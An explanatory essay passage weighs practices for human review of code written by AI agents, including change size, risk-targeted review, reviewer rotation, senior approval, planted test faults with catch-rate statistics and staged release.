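The most popular strategy has some other evidence behind it, but that evidence is hard to interpret. A CM Crossroads article about a large study of code reviews reports that authors had annotated their changes for reviewers in about 15% of cases, and that reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. The authors may have noticed and fixed their mistakes while explaining the code, but their notes may also have persuaded reviewers that nothing was wrong. Counting the faults that appeared after release would help distinguish these explanations.

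In the example with 2,000 changes, if authors removed half of the serious faults before review, the number released would fall from 11 to between five and six, even if reviewers still caught only 45% of the rest. But an author who doesn't understand an agent's code may find few faults, and an agent that checks its own work often repeats its original misunderstanding.

There is little direct evidence that reviewers catch more serious faults in smaller changes, though such changes should be easier to understand. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis in which larger pull requests were less likely to be merged, whichever agent wrote them, but merge rates don't measure how many faults reviewers miss. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers found significantly fewer problems in one of the two longest programs, but the programs also differed in other ways. Reviewers can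 miss faults in small changes too. Most of Braz and colleagues' participants missed the unchecked quantity in a change of only 145 lines.

Splitting up a large change can also hide how the parts work together. At Bashi AI, the eight linked pull requests together changed 1,325 lines in 56 files. The company required another approval of the combined change before it reached the main version, which is a sensible safeguard if the reviewer examines the whole change.

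Reviewing risky changes more closely makes better use of limited time, provided the team can tell which changes are risky. Suppose the 2,000 changes contain 20 serious faults, and reviewers miss 11 of them when they treat every change alike. If they instead spend most of their time on the fifth of changes they judge riskiest, they catch 70% of the faults there and 20% elsewhere. They miss eight faults in total if that fifth contains 16 of the 20, but 12 if the team misjudges the risk and it contains only eight.

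*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tests when AI reviewers miss bugs, which could help companies assign people to those cases. Braz and colleagues' results suggest asking those people to look specifically for security flaws, for example when a change affects logins or payments. But people may stop noticing a reminder to do this if every review includes it, and those who concentrate on security may miss other faults.

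Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one handles too many of an agent's pull requests, and having a second person inspect long runs of approvals. They have not tested either measure. Rotation could interrupt a habit of approving, but it would also assign changes to people who know the affected code less well. Reviewers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated the opposite approach, concentrating on a smaller part of the codebase, among the most helpful ways to manage their attention.

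The evidence for requiring a senior developer's approval is similarly weak. Longer professional experience did not significantly improve detection in either of Braz and colleagues' experiments, although senior staff may know their company's product and customers in ways those experiments couldn't test. They may also have the longest review queues. Bashi AI's records show that an approval from the technical lead's account doesn't necessarily mean the lead reviewed the change.

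Companies could plant test faults to measure the catch rate they currently lack, but they would need many faults for a useful estimate. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults, their true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. Detecting a fall from 60% to 45% with reasonable confidence would take about 170 planted faults before the change and another 170 after it. A large company could plant that many, but a team of ten probably couldn't. The faults would also have to resemble the ones agents make, and someone would have to remove every one before release.

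Staged release limits the damage from faults that everyone has missed. A company gives the new version to a small share of users, watches for problems, and restores the old version if something goes wrong. If 5% of users receive a change first and a fault shows up within an hour, the other 95% never encounter it. This protection doesn't depend on reviewers' attention, but a person or an automatic check still has to notice the problem. Staged release helps little with faults that go unnoticed for months, such as an error that slowly corrupts data, so careful review before release matters most for changes that could cause such faults.
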